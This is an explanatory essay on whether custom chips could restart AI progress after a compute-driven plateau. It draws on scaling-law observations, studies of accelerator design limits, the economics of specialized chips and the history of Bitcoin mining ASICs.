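# Could specialized chips restart stalled AI progress?

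## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A specialized chip does one kind of calculation faster or more cheaply than a general-purpose computer can. AI already depends on such chips. The claim is that if AI progress stalled because computing had become too expensive, a new chip could make the most expensive calculation so cheap that progress would restart abruptly. An abrupt restart would disrupt safety plans that count on a slow takeoff, in which weaker systems change the economy first and people have years to respond.

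Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software by trial and error. The system writes thousands of candidate programs for each exercise, a program called a verifier runs and checks them, and the training process reinforces whatever produced the ones that worked. Gains come quickly at first, but then each further gain, no bigger than the last, takes ten times as much computing. The company pays $100 million for one gain and $1 billion for the next, but declines to pay $10 billion for the one after that. A new chip then lets the system write candidate programs at a tenth of the cost. If writing them accounted for nearly all of the spending, the $10 billion gain now costs about $1 billion, and the company goes ahead.

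The tenfold steps simplify a pattern that people in the field have described. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This means that each tenfold increase in resources adds roughly the same amount of intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, points to the same pattern in OpenAI's charts for its o1 model. Accuracy on a hard school mathematics test rose in a straight line, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplied the amount of computing, so the line showed steeply diminishing returns.

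Diminishing returns of this kind do not by themselves produce a plateau, a period in which further effort or computing yields much smaller gains than before. Capability keeps rising by regular steps as long as developers multiply their computing every year. A plateau can begin when they can no longer afford to do so.

The logarithm also limits what the chip can do. A tenfold price cut lets the company take one more step, and a hundredfold cut lets it take two, before progress stalls again. For the restart to last, the extra step has to make later steps cheaper, so the claim usually relies on an improvement loop in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, describes how such a loop works. Researchers, human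 or artificial, look for better methods and need computing to test their ideas, so a cheaper chip lets them run more tests for the same money.

### Chips, training and inference

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can run any program, mostly one step after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many similar calculations at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images, but developers have since used them to train and run most AI. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has circuits fixed at manufacture for one task or a narrow family of tasks. TechTarget, a technology publisher, lists coffee makers, alarm clocks and network switches among the products that contain ASICs. A CPU may support hundreds of instructions, while an ASIC supports only a handful but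 uses a fraction of the power to run them. "Accelerator" is a loose term for any chip that outperforms a general-purpose processor at particular tasks.

The gain from a specialized chip depends on the chip it replaces. *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put the advantage of AI chips over CPUs at tens to thousands of times. It equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement from shrinking transistors. But AI developers already have most of that gain. CSET counted GPUs among its AI chips, and Google has for a decade used its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are ASICs for neural networks. A new chip would have to beat GPUs and TPUs, and even a huge advantage over CPUs is little evidence that it can.

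AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, using large amounts of text or practice. Inference is running the trained model to get output. A language model's output comes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The two overlap in the software example, because the system learns from attempts that it produces by running inference thousands of times. A chip that can only run models, like several already on the market in 2026, might therefore also reduce the cost of training them.

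Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of the kind neural networks consist of. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current era in 2012, trained for under a week on two graphics cards and took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The largest training run in figures published by the research institute Epoch AI as of mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

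### Four premises

For a chip to restart progress in the way the example describes, four things have to be true together:

1. The stall comes from the price of one computation, and that computation stays the same for long enough that engineers can build a chip around it.
2. A custom chip cuts the price by a large factor, compared with the AI chips already in use.
3. The chip arrives faster than others can respond, whether they are rival developers, makers of ordinary chips or governments.
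4. Cheaper computation turns into more capable AI.

The precedent of Bitcoin mining makes the claim attractive, because mining chips became enormously better at one fixed calculation. AI methods have been less stable. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and so use far more computation on inference for each question. Designers who finalized a chip two years earlier would have planned for a different mix of computation.

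Timing matters because ordinary chips keep improving. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate a tenfold improvement takes almost six years, so a chip that offered ten times today's performance per dollar would be almost six years ahead if it went on sale tomorrow. If it took three years to arrive, its advantage would shrink to about threefold, because ordinary chips would have improved more than threefold by then. Better software also narrows the gap. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the equivalent price did for any other transformative technology. A sudden improvement in chip prices may look much smaller when compared with that overall decline.

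### The 2018 forecast

The best-known early statement of the hope that specialized chips would advance AI is OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated that the computing used for prominent AI results grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. It grew roughly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months.

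Custom hardware accounted for part of this trend, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI listed AI-specific chips first among the reasons the trend might continue. Many startups were developing them, and some promised substantially more computing per watt within a year or two. OpenAI also expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency. It warned only against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term. In this account, chips help sustain a trend that is already fast. This is much weaker than the claim that they could restart progress after a plateau.

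Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that growth at this pace would soon become unaffordable. According to the summary of the argument in *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from March 2019, the computing a dollar could buy was growing some four to twelve times more slowly than the computing used in the biggest projects. Spending had to rise to make up the difference, and even companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep that up for only about two and a half years. The same post reports the researcher Ben Garfinkel's view that if recent progress had required such vast increases in computing, people should expect less from the next increase than they had supposed.

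Cheaper chips could not sustain the trend for long either. In CSET's *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report that borrowed OpenAI's title, allowing for a falling price of computation extended the trendline by only a few months. The gain is small because the trend grows so quickly. If the largest projects need ten times more computing every year, a chip that is ten times better covers only one year of growth.

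In the event growth slowed to about fivefold a year from 2020, by Epoch AI's count, and if the tenfold trend had held from AlphaGo Zero onward, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used some ten thousand times more computing than Grok 4 did. The startups' chips did not carry even the slower trend: Araki and Lorica, in *Specialized Hardware for AI*, looked back in 2023 and found that the training of large models had long relied on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, whose software newcomers lacked the resources to match. (Araki works for Intel's investment arm, which had a stake in one of the startups.)

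### Three kinds of stall

OpenAI's analysis attributed AI progress to algorithms, data and computing. A lack of any one of them could stall progress, and whether a specialized chip would help depends on which one is lacking.

The example assumes that progress stalls from a lack of computing power, and published research gives reasons to think this could happen. The leading developers have recently added computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a growing share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* expects that once their share is large, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make. Developers have also been training for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018 to longer runs, and estimates that runs will reach their sensible maximum of about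 nine months around 2027. Developers could then use more chips instead of longer runs, but this would cost more.

Ord also makes a more specific argument about reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in the software example. A developer can improve a reasoning model's answers by giving it more of this training or by letting it write more before it answers, which uses more inference. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark data for OpenAI's models and finds that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference typically takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers managed such increases because they started with very little reinforcement learning, and Ord expects further ones to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on this kind of scaling are thin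 and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Ord's ratio is a reason to take a price-driven plateau seriously, but it is too rough to predict when one would occur.

When AI progress stalls for lack of data or reliable checks, the developer has spare computing power but too little for the system to learn from. Programs and mathematical proofs suit trial and error because a machine can check whether they work. Business plans don't, because no verifier can grade them immediately, so a company that generated ten times as many would still have no way to pick out the good ones.

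The remaining possibility is that progress stalls for lack of ideas, because nobody knows how to make good use of more computing or data. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that massive computing sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running.

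A specialized chip directly relieves only a shortage of computing, but it might indirectly help with the other shortages. Cheaper computing lets researchers try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, and a system can sometimes use it to generate its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. But the extra computing was useful to AlphaGo Zero only because the rules of Go already provided a reliable way to determine who had won.

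Anyone deciding whether to develop a chip during a plateau would also struggle to tell which kind of stall they faced, because in all three, progress would slow even as spending rose. A company could spend years developing a chip to relieve an apparent shortage of computing power and learn only afterwards that it had lacked ideas.

### AI progress in late 2026

AI progress had not stalled by December 2026, so the question assumes a plateau that may never come. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

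The most detailed evidence comes from inside one developer, Anthropic. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks with its internal data and concluded that its models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Even the lowest estimate means that progress is speeding up slightly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

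There is serious dispute about what such measurements mean for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It finds that the tasks AI can complete there are far shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI still grew between June and October, so Naam's objection is to the predicted rate of progress.

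*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the finding is right, the shortage that a new chip would relieve had not yet begun to slow at least one of the leading developers.

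## Where a custom chip's speed comes from, and what limits it

An ASIC has the same kind of transistors as other chips, but it is faster because it uses less energy and less of its area on anything but the calculation itself. Energy limits speed because a chip can shed only so much heat. If each calculation takes a tenth of the energy, the chip can do ten times as many per second before it overheats. The gain is therefore largest over a chip that wastes a lot of energy and area, such as a CPU.

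### Where the savings come from

An ASIC's largest saving over a CPU comes from not having to process instructions. A CPU has to fetch each instruction from memory, decode it, find the numbers it refers to and keep track of what comes next. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) puts the energy of one instruction on a fast CPU at 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes 0.032 picojoules, about 1/8,000 of that total. An ASIC has the sequence of steps built into its wiring, so it has no instructions to fetch.

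A designer can also save energy and chip space by storing numbers with fewer digits, since neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding. According to figures from Dally, the chief scientist of the GPU maker Nvidia, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes 0.2. The 8-bit circuit is about 27 times smaller, so many more fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need less energy to move. But these savings are limited, because a designer who has already gone from 32 bits to 4 has very few left to remove.

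Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Reading a 32-bit number takes about 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip and 640 from a separate memory chip. One read from the separate chip uses as much energy as multiplying 8-bit numbers 3,200 times. A custom chip can avoid most of these reads by keeping numbers close to the arithmetic circuits, but only if the calculation uses the same numbers many times.

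The remaining source of speed is parallelism, or doing many calculations at once. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare an Intel CPU that can do 28 calculations at a time with an Nvidia GPU that can do 3,584. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the speed, and it waits longer for data from even its nearest memory, but it is much faster on work that splits into many independent pieces. In Nvidia's own tests, the GPU was 5 times as fast on a plasma physics program and more than 35 times as fast on AlexNet. Parallelism alone doesn't make a chip more energy-efficient, since a thousand circuits use about a thousand times the power of one. To save energy too, the designer has to fit the circuits to the task, so that each result passes straight to the circuit that uses it next.

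### Why the gain is sometimes thousands and sometimes almost nothing

Video compression shows how these savings combine. A general-purpose chip with four processors used about 500 times as much energy as an ASIC to compress a frame of high-definition video. Adding circuits that apply one instruction to many numbers at once, as a GPU does, cut the energy tenfold, to about 50 times the ASIC's. About 90% of that energy still went to overhead, because the additions and subtractions were so small. Engineers narrowed the gap to about threefold only by adding circuits for particular steps of the compression method, such as one that compares 256 pixels in a single clock cycle. One step has to process its data in sequence, and even a purpose-built circuit cut that step's energy only eightfold.

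Eliminating overhead would improve a newer GPU's efficiency much less than a CPU's. According to Dally, a GPU spends 30 picojoules fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its numbers. When the instruction multiplies and adds a single pair of 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes 1.5 picojoules, so overhead accounts for 95% of the total. But newer GPUs have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The 8-bit version spends 160 picojoules on arithmetic and the same 30 on overhead. A custom chip that eliminated that overhead would use 16% less energy, a gain of about 1.2 times, compared with a gain of thousands of times from eliminating the overhead of the CPU's addition.

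Memory traffic sets a similar limit. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) points out that most CPU programs use more energy in the memory system than in the processor, and concludes that very large gains are possible only if the memory is mostly idle. By the energy figures above, a CPU that fetches a new number from a separate memory chip for every 8-bit multiplication uses about 890 picojoules each time, including 640 for the fetch. An ASIC still has to make the fetch, so it uses about 640 picojoules, and its advantage is only 1.4 times. If the program instead uses each number a thousand times, the fetch energy falls to 0.64 picojoules per multiplication, and the ASIC's advantage rises to about 300 times. (The figures come from different generations of chips, so only the rough sizes matter.) Getting from the first case to the second often means rewriting the algorithm, which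 a better chip can't do by itself.

### The accelerator wall

These savings explain the jump from a general-purpose chip to a specialized one, but not how specialized chips improve after that. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked how much of the later improvement came from better design and how much from better manufacturing. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation with smaller transistors. A designer who moves to a newer generation gets more transistors, which are usually faster and use less energy, even if the design itself is no better.

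To separate the two, Fuchs and Wentzlaff treated the improvement from one chip to the next as a product:

measured gain = gain from better transistors × gain from better design

The second factor is called the chip specialization return. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one but its transistors should have made it four times as fast, its specialization return is one half, which means its design uses its transistors less effectively than the old design did.

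To estimate the first factor, they collected the published specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They used these to model how many transistors fit on a chip of a given size and generation, and how many can run at once without exceeding the chip's power limit. A very large 5 nm chip could in principle do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45 nm one, but an 800-watt limit reduces that to about 300 times.

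They applied the method to four kinds of chip. The projections in the table are for chips made at 5 nm, which they assumed would be the last generation of transistors.

| Task and type of chip | Measured gain in speed | Part due to better design | Further gain projected in speed | Further gain projected in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, ASICs | 64 times | None for the best chips | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
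| Game graphics, GPUs | 13–16 times | 1.0–1.6 times | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Image recognition, FPGAs | 9–24 times | Up to 6 times | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |
| Bitcoin mining, ASICs | About 600 times | About 2 times | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |

In three of the four cases, nearly all the improvement came from better transistors. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as Fuchs and Wentzlaff's baseline decoder and used them slightly less effectively. Graphics chips at 16 nm used their transistors about as well as those at 65 nm had. In mining, most of the benefit of specialization came when miners switched to a new type of chip, and the design hardly improved after that.

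The speed of a custom chip is limited partly by the fixed structure of the calculation it runs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff represented calculations as graphs, in which each step points to the steps that need its result. More circuits can speed up a calculation only until all the steps that could run at the same time do so. After that, the longest chain of dependent steps sets the time. A designer could escape this limit by storing the answer to every possible input in a table, but the table doubles in size with each extra bit of input. For 64 bits, it would need more than 18 billion billion entries.

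Fuchs and Wentzlaff also simulated accelerators for 16 tasks, including encryption, sorting and a simple neural network, with transistors from 45 nm down to 5 nm. Parallel circuits contributed most of the speed, and better transistors contributed most of the energy savings. Since parallel circuits need more transistors, both gains depended on advances in chip manufacturing. They concluded that specialized chips would stop improving soon after transistors did.

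They described this as a paradox on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects. Simple, fixed, highly parallel calculations suit custom chips, but these same traits mean that designers soon run out of ways to improve the chips. This pattern suggests that if a specialized chip restarted AI progress, it would provide one large jump, followed by improvement at about the pace of transistors.

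The evidence on AI is the weakest part of the study. Image recognition was the only case where design was still improving quickly, and the data covered only four years. The chips were FPGAs, while most AI runs on GPUs and TPUs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the improvement to level off as the field matured, but had not yet seen this happen. The projections are also imprecise, as the wide range for video decoding shows, and they stop at the 5 nm generation, which manufacturing has since moved beyond.

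### Design and transistors in AI chips

Design has contributed much more to the speed of AI chips than better transistors have. Dally estimated that the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running neural networks rose about 1,000 times in the ten years to 2023. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to instructions that do more arithmetic at once, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. In a talk posted in June 2026 in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he put the gain at 5,000 times over 12 years, again mostly from design. By then the chips could use 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia had begun to combine several pieces of silicon in one package.

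These are peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and they come from Nvidia, which sells GPUs. They still matter because Nvidia has already used the techniques a maker of custom chips would try first, and most of them work only once. For example, a rival can't repeat the 16-fold gain from shortening numbers, because the numbers now have only 4 bits.

*Defying Moore*, an analysis in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, measures the two contributions separately for AI. It first finds that moving an AI chip from 12 nm to 3 nm without changing its design would speed up typical workloads, such as large language models, by at most 2.9 times. People would traditionally expect about 8 times from three generations of progress. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm would give at most 1.45 times.

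The gain is small because newer transistors speed up only part of the work. In the analysis, a language model job that runs for 100 seconds on the 12 nm chip would spend about 64 seconds limited by arithmetic, 26 limited by how fast data can move to and from memory, and 10 on other delays. At 3 nm, the arithmetic runs about 14.5 times faster and takes just over 4 seconds, and the other delays shrink to about 4 seconds. The 26 seconds of memory traffic don't change, because memory speed doesn't depend on the chip's transistor size. The job now takes about 34 seconds, which is 2.9 times faster. In a test on two real generations of Nvidia GPUs, the method matched or overestimated the measured gain on all six AI applications, so 2.9 is more likely to be too high than too low.

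They then modelled a 12 nm chip called Galileo to see what better design could do without better transistors, and compared it with two Nvidia GPUs, the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100. Galileo leaves out some of a GPU's general-purpose machinery, such as its large store for intermediate results. Small programmable units push data to the circuits that will need it, so the circuits don't have to request it.

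A version of Galileo with about the same peak arithmetic speed as the A100 ran a standard set of AI tests 2.5 times faster on inference and 2.2 times faster on training, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. It was faster because it kept its arithmetic circuits busy. A larger version was only 1.4 times faster than the H100 on inference and 1.1 times faster on training. The researchers had to make this version as big as a factory can print, and it still had less arithmetic capacity than the H100.

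Nobody has built Galileo, so these results come from simulation. The larger version was also slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test program most like today's large language models, because the H100 automatically switches to 8-bit numbers for part of the work. The researchers argue that Galileo could do the same. Even so, their evidence suggests that a better design could make up for being two generations behind in manufacturing, and would be faster than a good GPU by a small multiple.

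This seems to contradict Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who found that transistors mattered most, but the two studies made different comparisons. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mostly followed one type of chip through successive versions in fields where designers had already found the best ideas. *Defying Moore* compared a specialized design with GPUs, which keep some general-purpose features, in a field that was still changing. Both results are consistent with a gain from specialization that comes early and then fades. Neither study shows how much of that gain AI chips have already had.

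### When a specialized chip pays

Even a much faster chip may not be worth making. Designing a chip costs tens of millions of dollars no matter how few are sold, so a specialized chip for a small market is expensive. Thompson and Spanuth compare it with what a buyer could get for the same price, an ordinary chip now and a series of better ones later. The specialized chip is worthwhile if it does more computing in total than the ordinary chips would.

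They write the condition as

P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The left side is the specialized chip's speed divided by that of today's ordinary chip. T is the number of years over which a series of ordinary chips would cost as much as the specialized chip, and r is the continuously compounded rate at which ordinary chips improve. The required advantage rises steeply when ordinary chips improve quickly or when the specialized chip sells in small numbers, because low volume raises its price and so lengthens T.

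Thompson and Spanuth assumed that a specialized chip costs $30 million to design (for an older generation of manufacturing) and $50 to make, and that the buyer replaces ordinary chips every four years. The table shows how many specialized chips the maker has to sell under these assumptions.

| Speed advantage of the specialized chip | Ordinary chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Ordinary chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
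|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

If 83,000 are sold, the specialized chip costs about four times as much as an ordinary one. For the same money, a buyer could get one specialized chip now or four ordinary ones over about 16 years. If ordinary chips get 48% faster each year, the last of the four would be roughly a hundred times as fast as the first, or about as fast as the specialized chip.

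CPU improvement slowed after 2004, which made specialized chips much more attractive. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into "fast lane" tasks, which get their own chips, and "slow lane" tasks, which stay on CPUs that barely improve. AI is already in the fast lane. Epoch AI's growth figure for AI chips, 49% a year, matches the harder column of the table. A stall in AI progress would not by itself slow that growth, because chipmakers could keep improving their chips even if AI models stopped improving.

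The exact thresholds don't carry over to AI, because a leading AI chip costs far more than $50 to make and far more than $30 million to design. A company that needed hundreds of thousands of chips might still be a large enough market by itself. The length of time is a bigger obstacle, because the condition assumes that the specialized chip stays useful for all of T. In the tenfold case at 48% a year, T is over nine years, and AI methods have seldom kept the same mix of computation that long.

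Rewriting software for a new chip adds to the cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that it costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a 100,000-line program and about $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines.

### How much is left for AI

People debating the future of AI on internet forums have disagreed widely about how much a custom chip could still add. One optimistic estimate is a gain of 10 to 1,000 times for new kinds of task and 2 to 50 times for existing ones. The argument is that moving neural networks from simple CPU code to GPUs and TPUs has already brought a gain of 100 to 400 times, so custom chips could bring a similar gain for the next important task. A chip whose layout follows the logic of a single program can also do things that no ordinary processor can. To sort a list, for example, it could have a small comparing circuit between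 each pair of neighbouring memory cells and swap many pairs at once.

The sceptics reply that GPUs and TPUs have already captured most of the gain. They say each move to a more specialized chip raised the share of transistors doing useful arithmetic, and that share can't go above 100%, so they think less than a tenfold improvement remains. They add that removing the remaining control circuitry makes a chip too inflexible for almost anyone to use, and that if custom chips were 10,000 times better than GPUs, nobody would still be training models on GPUs.

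Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the new chip with. When challenged, the proponent of the higher range said that the thousandfold figure was relative to CPUs, and that TPUs were within a factor of about four of the practical optimum for the work they do. The proponent thought it mattered more to get a chip as good as a TPU within days of someone inventing a new method, instead of the years it takes now.

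A cryptography researcher gave a still higher figure, 100,000 times. The researcher believed Bitcoin mining had gained that much by moving from GPUs to ASICs, and assumed neural networks would gain a similar amount. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data don't support this use of the number. In their data, the best mining ASIC has about 600,000 times the performance of an early CPU for the same chip area, but that includes a factor of about 300 from better transistors.

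A custom chip could be hundreds or thousands of times faster than the chips AI developers already use only if the computation holding back progress were one that GPUs do badly. That computation would have to spend most of its energy on control, use simple numbers, split into many parallel parts and seldom need distant memory. A search procedure or a verifier might fit these conditions better than a neural network.

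The sceptics' argument assumes that AI will keep depending mainly on multiplying blocks of numbers, where Dally's figures show that little overhead remains. It also assumes that the share of useful transistors is a good measure of waste, which is more doubtful. That measure ignores the energy and time spent moving data, as well as the use of numbers with fewer bits.

An Nvidia test chip ran BERT with almost no loss of accuracy and did 95.6 trillion operations per joule, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. But the chip measured only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where circuits run slowest. It also used 4-bit numbers, while the H100's figure is for 8-bit ones. Nvidia has since added support for 4-bit numbers to its GPUs, so ordinary AI chips already have part of that tenfold advantage.

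## Custom chips in Bitcoin mining and codebreaking

Custom chips have produced their largest performance gains in Bitcoin mining and codebreaking, where computers work by guessing. A Bitcoin miner tries numbers until one meets a target, and a codebreaker tries keys until one unlocks a message. Every guess takes the same short calculation, and a computer can immediately tell whether it was right.

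Bitcoin is a digital currency whose transactions go into a public ledger. About every ten minutes, one computer in its network wins the right to add a block of new transactions, and its owner, called a miner, receives newly created bitcoins. Each computer competes by combining its block's data with a number and running the combination twice through SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. To win, it has to find a number that gives a result below a set target. Miners call each try a hash. Nobody knows a better method than trying numbers one after another, so a miner's chance of winning depends only on their share of all the hashes.

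### From CPUs to ASICs in four years

When Bitcoin began in January 2009, people mined it on ordinary CPUs, and four to eight processor cores could have supplied the 7 million hashes a second that the starting target was set for. The figures below come from *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017), except the CPU's power in the table, which is Intel's rating of 130 watts.

| Hardware | First mined | Example | Million hashes a second, per chip | Million hashes per joule |
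|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 33 | 0.25 |
| GPU | September 2010 (20 months later) | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 675 | 3.4 |
| FPGA | June 2011 (9 months later) | Xilinx Spartan-6 | 215 | 14–22 |
| ASIC, 130 nm | January 2013 (19 months later) | ASICMiner Block Erupter | 330 | 130 |
| ASIC, 55 nm | Mid-2013 | BitFury | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| ASIC, 16 nm | Mid-2015 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 71,000 | 10,200 |

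The first ASIC was about half as fast as the GPU, but it drew 2.5 watts while the GPU drew about 200. Eighty of the ASICs could therefore run on the power of one graphics card and together compute about 40 times as many hashes as the GPU.

GPUs caught on first because anyone who could assemble a PC could use them. Hobbyists hung five graphics cards above one cheap motherboard, and one cooled a rack of 69 cards with a row of box fans. FPGAs used as little as a fifth of the energy, but they cost more for the same speed and took a year or two to break even, and many hadn't done so when ASICs arrived.

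According to *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013), early Bitcoin users, rather than the chip industry, organized and financed the new hardware, which outperformed anything from Intel or Nvidia by orders of magnitude. Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company that already sold FPGA miners, took the first orders for ASIC machines in June 2012, promising 20 to 50 times as many bitcoins per dollar as GPUs could earn. The following month, three people in China founded ASICMiner, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from controlling the network as the only supplier. ASICMiner raised about $160,000 online, finished its specifications in September and had machines mining by mid-February 2013. A third company, Avalon, had delivered the first ASIC machine to a customer on 30 January. The machine cost 108 bitcoins and earned about 15 on its first day.

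Butterfly Labs announced its chip first but shipped months late. The chip used four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every machine built around it. Clearing the backlog took nearly a year.

*Bitcoin Mining*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes the development of Bitcoin mining chips as perhaps the fastest in the history of chipmaking. The companies saved time by basing their designs on FPGA miners and aiming for a chip that worked rather than the best possible one. ASICMiner and Avalon also used older manufacturing processes, at 130 and 110 nm, when the best GPUs were made at 28 nm.

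Buyers didn't always get the savings. Avalon's first machines cost about $20 for each billion hashes a second, compared with about $670 for the GPU. But when ASICMiner began selling the Block Erupter as a USB stick, it charged 2 bitcoins, about $200 at the time, which made a billion hashes a second cost about as much as on a GPU. The price fell quickly as competitors' machines arrived. A company with the only chip of its kind can keep most of the gain, either by charging what the chip will earn or, as ASICMiner first planned, by not selling it.

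### Why the jump was so large

A hash takes a few thousand simple operations on 32-bit whole numbers, mostly additions, logical comparisons and rotations of the digits. SHA-256 performs them in 64 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. Adding circuits can't shorten that chain, but separate guesses don't depend on each other. Designers therefore gave each round its own circuits and passed guesses from round to round, as on an assembly line. Each guess still takes many clock cycles, but the chip finishes one every cycle.

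A rotation that always moves digits by the same distance needs no circuit in an ASIC, because the designer can connect the wires to different places. A GPU has to fetch and carry out an instruction for it. Mining also leaves the GPU's floating-point circuits unused.

Mining's small memory needs matter even more. The data for each guess fits in a small amount of on-chip memory between rounds of hashing, so mining almost never requires the slow, energy-intensive reads from a separate memory chip that limit many other accelerators.

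Comparing the Block Erupter with the GPU understates the effect of specialization, because the Block Erupter used much older transistors. By early 2014 several companies had 28 nm ASICs, the same transistor generation as the Radeon HD 7970. These ASICs made about 1,400 million hashes per joule, over 400 times as many as the GPU. A custom chip can therefore be hundreds of times more energy-efficient than a GPU without better manufacturing, if the GPU is as poorly suited to the task as it is to Bitcoin mining.

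Mining is also one of the few calculations in which every additional operation raises expected income. A miner who computes 1% of the network's hashes can expect 1% of the new bitcoins, so buyers and investors could estimate what a faster chip would earn before anyone had made it. From November 2010, miners could join pools that split the rewards in proportion to the work, which gave them a steady income instead of a rare large prize.

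### Catching up with the chip industry

Mining ASICs became about 100 times more energy-efficient between the first 130 nm chips and the 16 nm ones. Most of the improvement after the first ASICs came from better transistors, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff found, because the first designs had already removed nearly everything that wasn't part of the hash. (Taylor also puts the 16 nm chips at 8,000 times the efficiency of GPU miners. The gains of 40 and 100 times multiply to only 4,000, so the higher figure presumably refers to less efficient GPUs than the 7970.)

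Chip design could still determine which companies survived. BitFury's 55 nm chip of mid-2013 used 0.8 watts for each billion hashes a second, while its rivals' first 28 nm chips used more than 1.1 watts. BitFury had drawn its circuits by hand and reused the same circuits for every round of the hash calculation. It later wired chips in series, which eliminated the power converters that made up 20–40% of the cost of a mining server. HashFast and CoinTerra, two American companies with 28 nm chips, had not expected so many efficient machines to reach the network before theirs, and both went out of business.

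The fast progress after 2013 was mostly catching up. Miners went from 130 nm to 16 nm chips in two and a half years, while the chip industry had taken about fourteen years to develop those generations. Once miners were using the newest manufacturing processes, they had to wait for improvements like everyone else. By Bitmain's own specifications, the efficiency of its miners improved less than sixfold in seven years, from 98 joules per trillion hashes for the Antminer S9 of 2016 to 17.5 for the S21 of 2023.

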